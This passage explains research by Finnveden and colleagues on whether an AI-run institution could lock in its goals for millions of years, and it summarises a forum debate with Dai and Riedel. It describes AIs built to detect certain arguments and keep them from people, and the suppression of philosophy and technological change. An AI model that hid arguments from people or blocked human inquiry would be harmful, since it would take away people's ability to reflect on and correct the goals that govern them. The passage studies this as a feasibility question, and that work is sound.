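An institution could prevent much of this drift by giving up most learning. Finnveden and colleagues describe several degrees of caution. If an argument kept making the judges disagree, the institution could build simple AIs to recognise it and keep it away from everyone else. It could stop all philosophy that might lead members to question its goals. Even incoherent goals could then last, because nobody would examine them. At the extreme, it could also halt technology and social change, so that its members only faced situations its founders had already considered. This possibility makes Finnveden and colleagues especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years.

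A civilisation that stopped too early might never learn to leave Earth, which will become uninhabitable in one or two billion years. It would also have to stop everyone else from developing better AI, and it might eventually meet aliens who had not stopped. In the forum discussion, Finnveden outlined the cautious policy and said it seemed like a bad idea. Most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy.

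Dai doubted that an institution could stop philosophy and keep technology, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. In response to Dai's objections, Riedel said that he and his co-authors were mostly arguing that lock-in was feasible, not desirable. Dai answered that feasibility was the less important question, because if the only workable method sacrificed 99 per cent of the future's potential value, people would need to know that first.

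Finnveden and colleagues seem to prefer an institution that resists all changes except those from sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its members could keep learning, but its supervisors would have to tell honest reflection from clever but mistaken arguments, possibly in a colony whose reasoning nobody at home could check for years.
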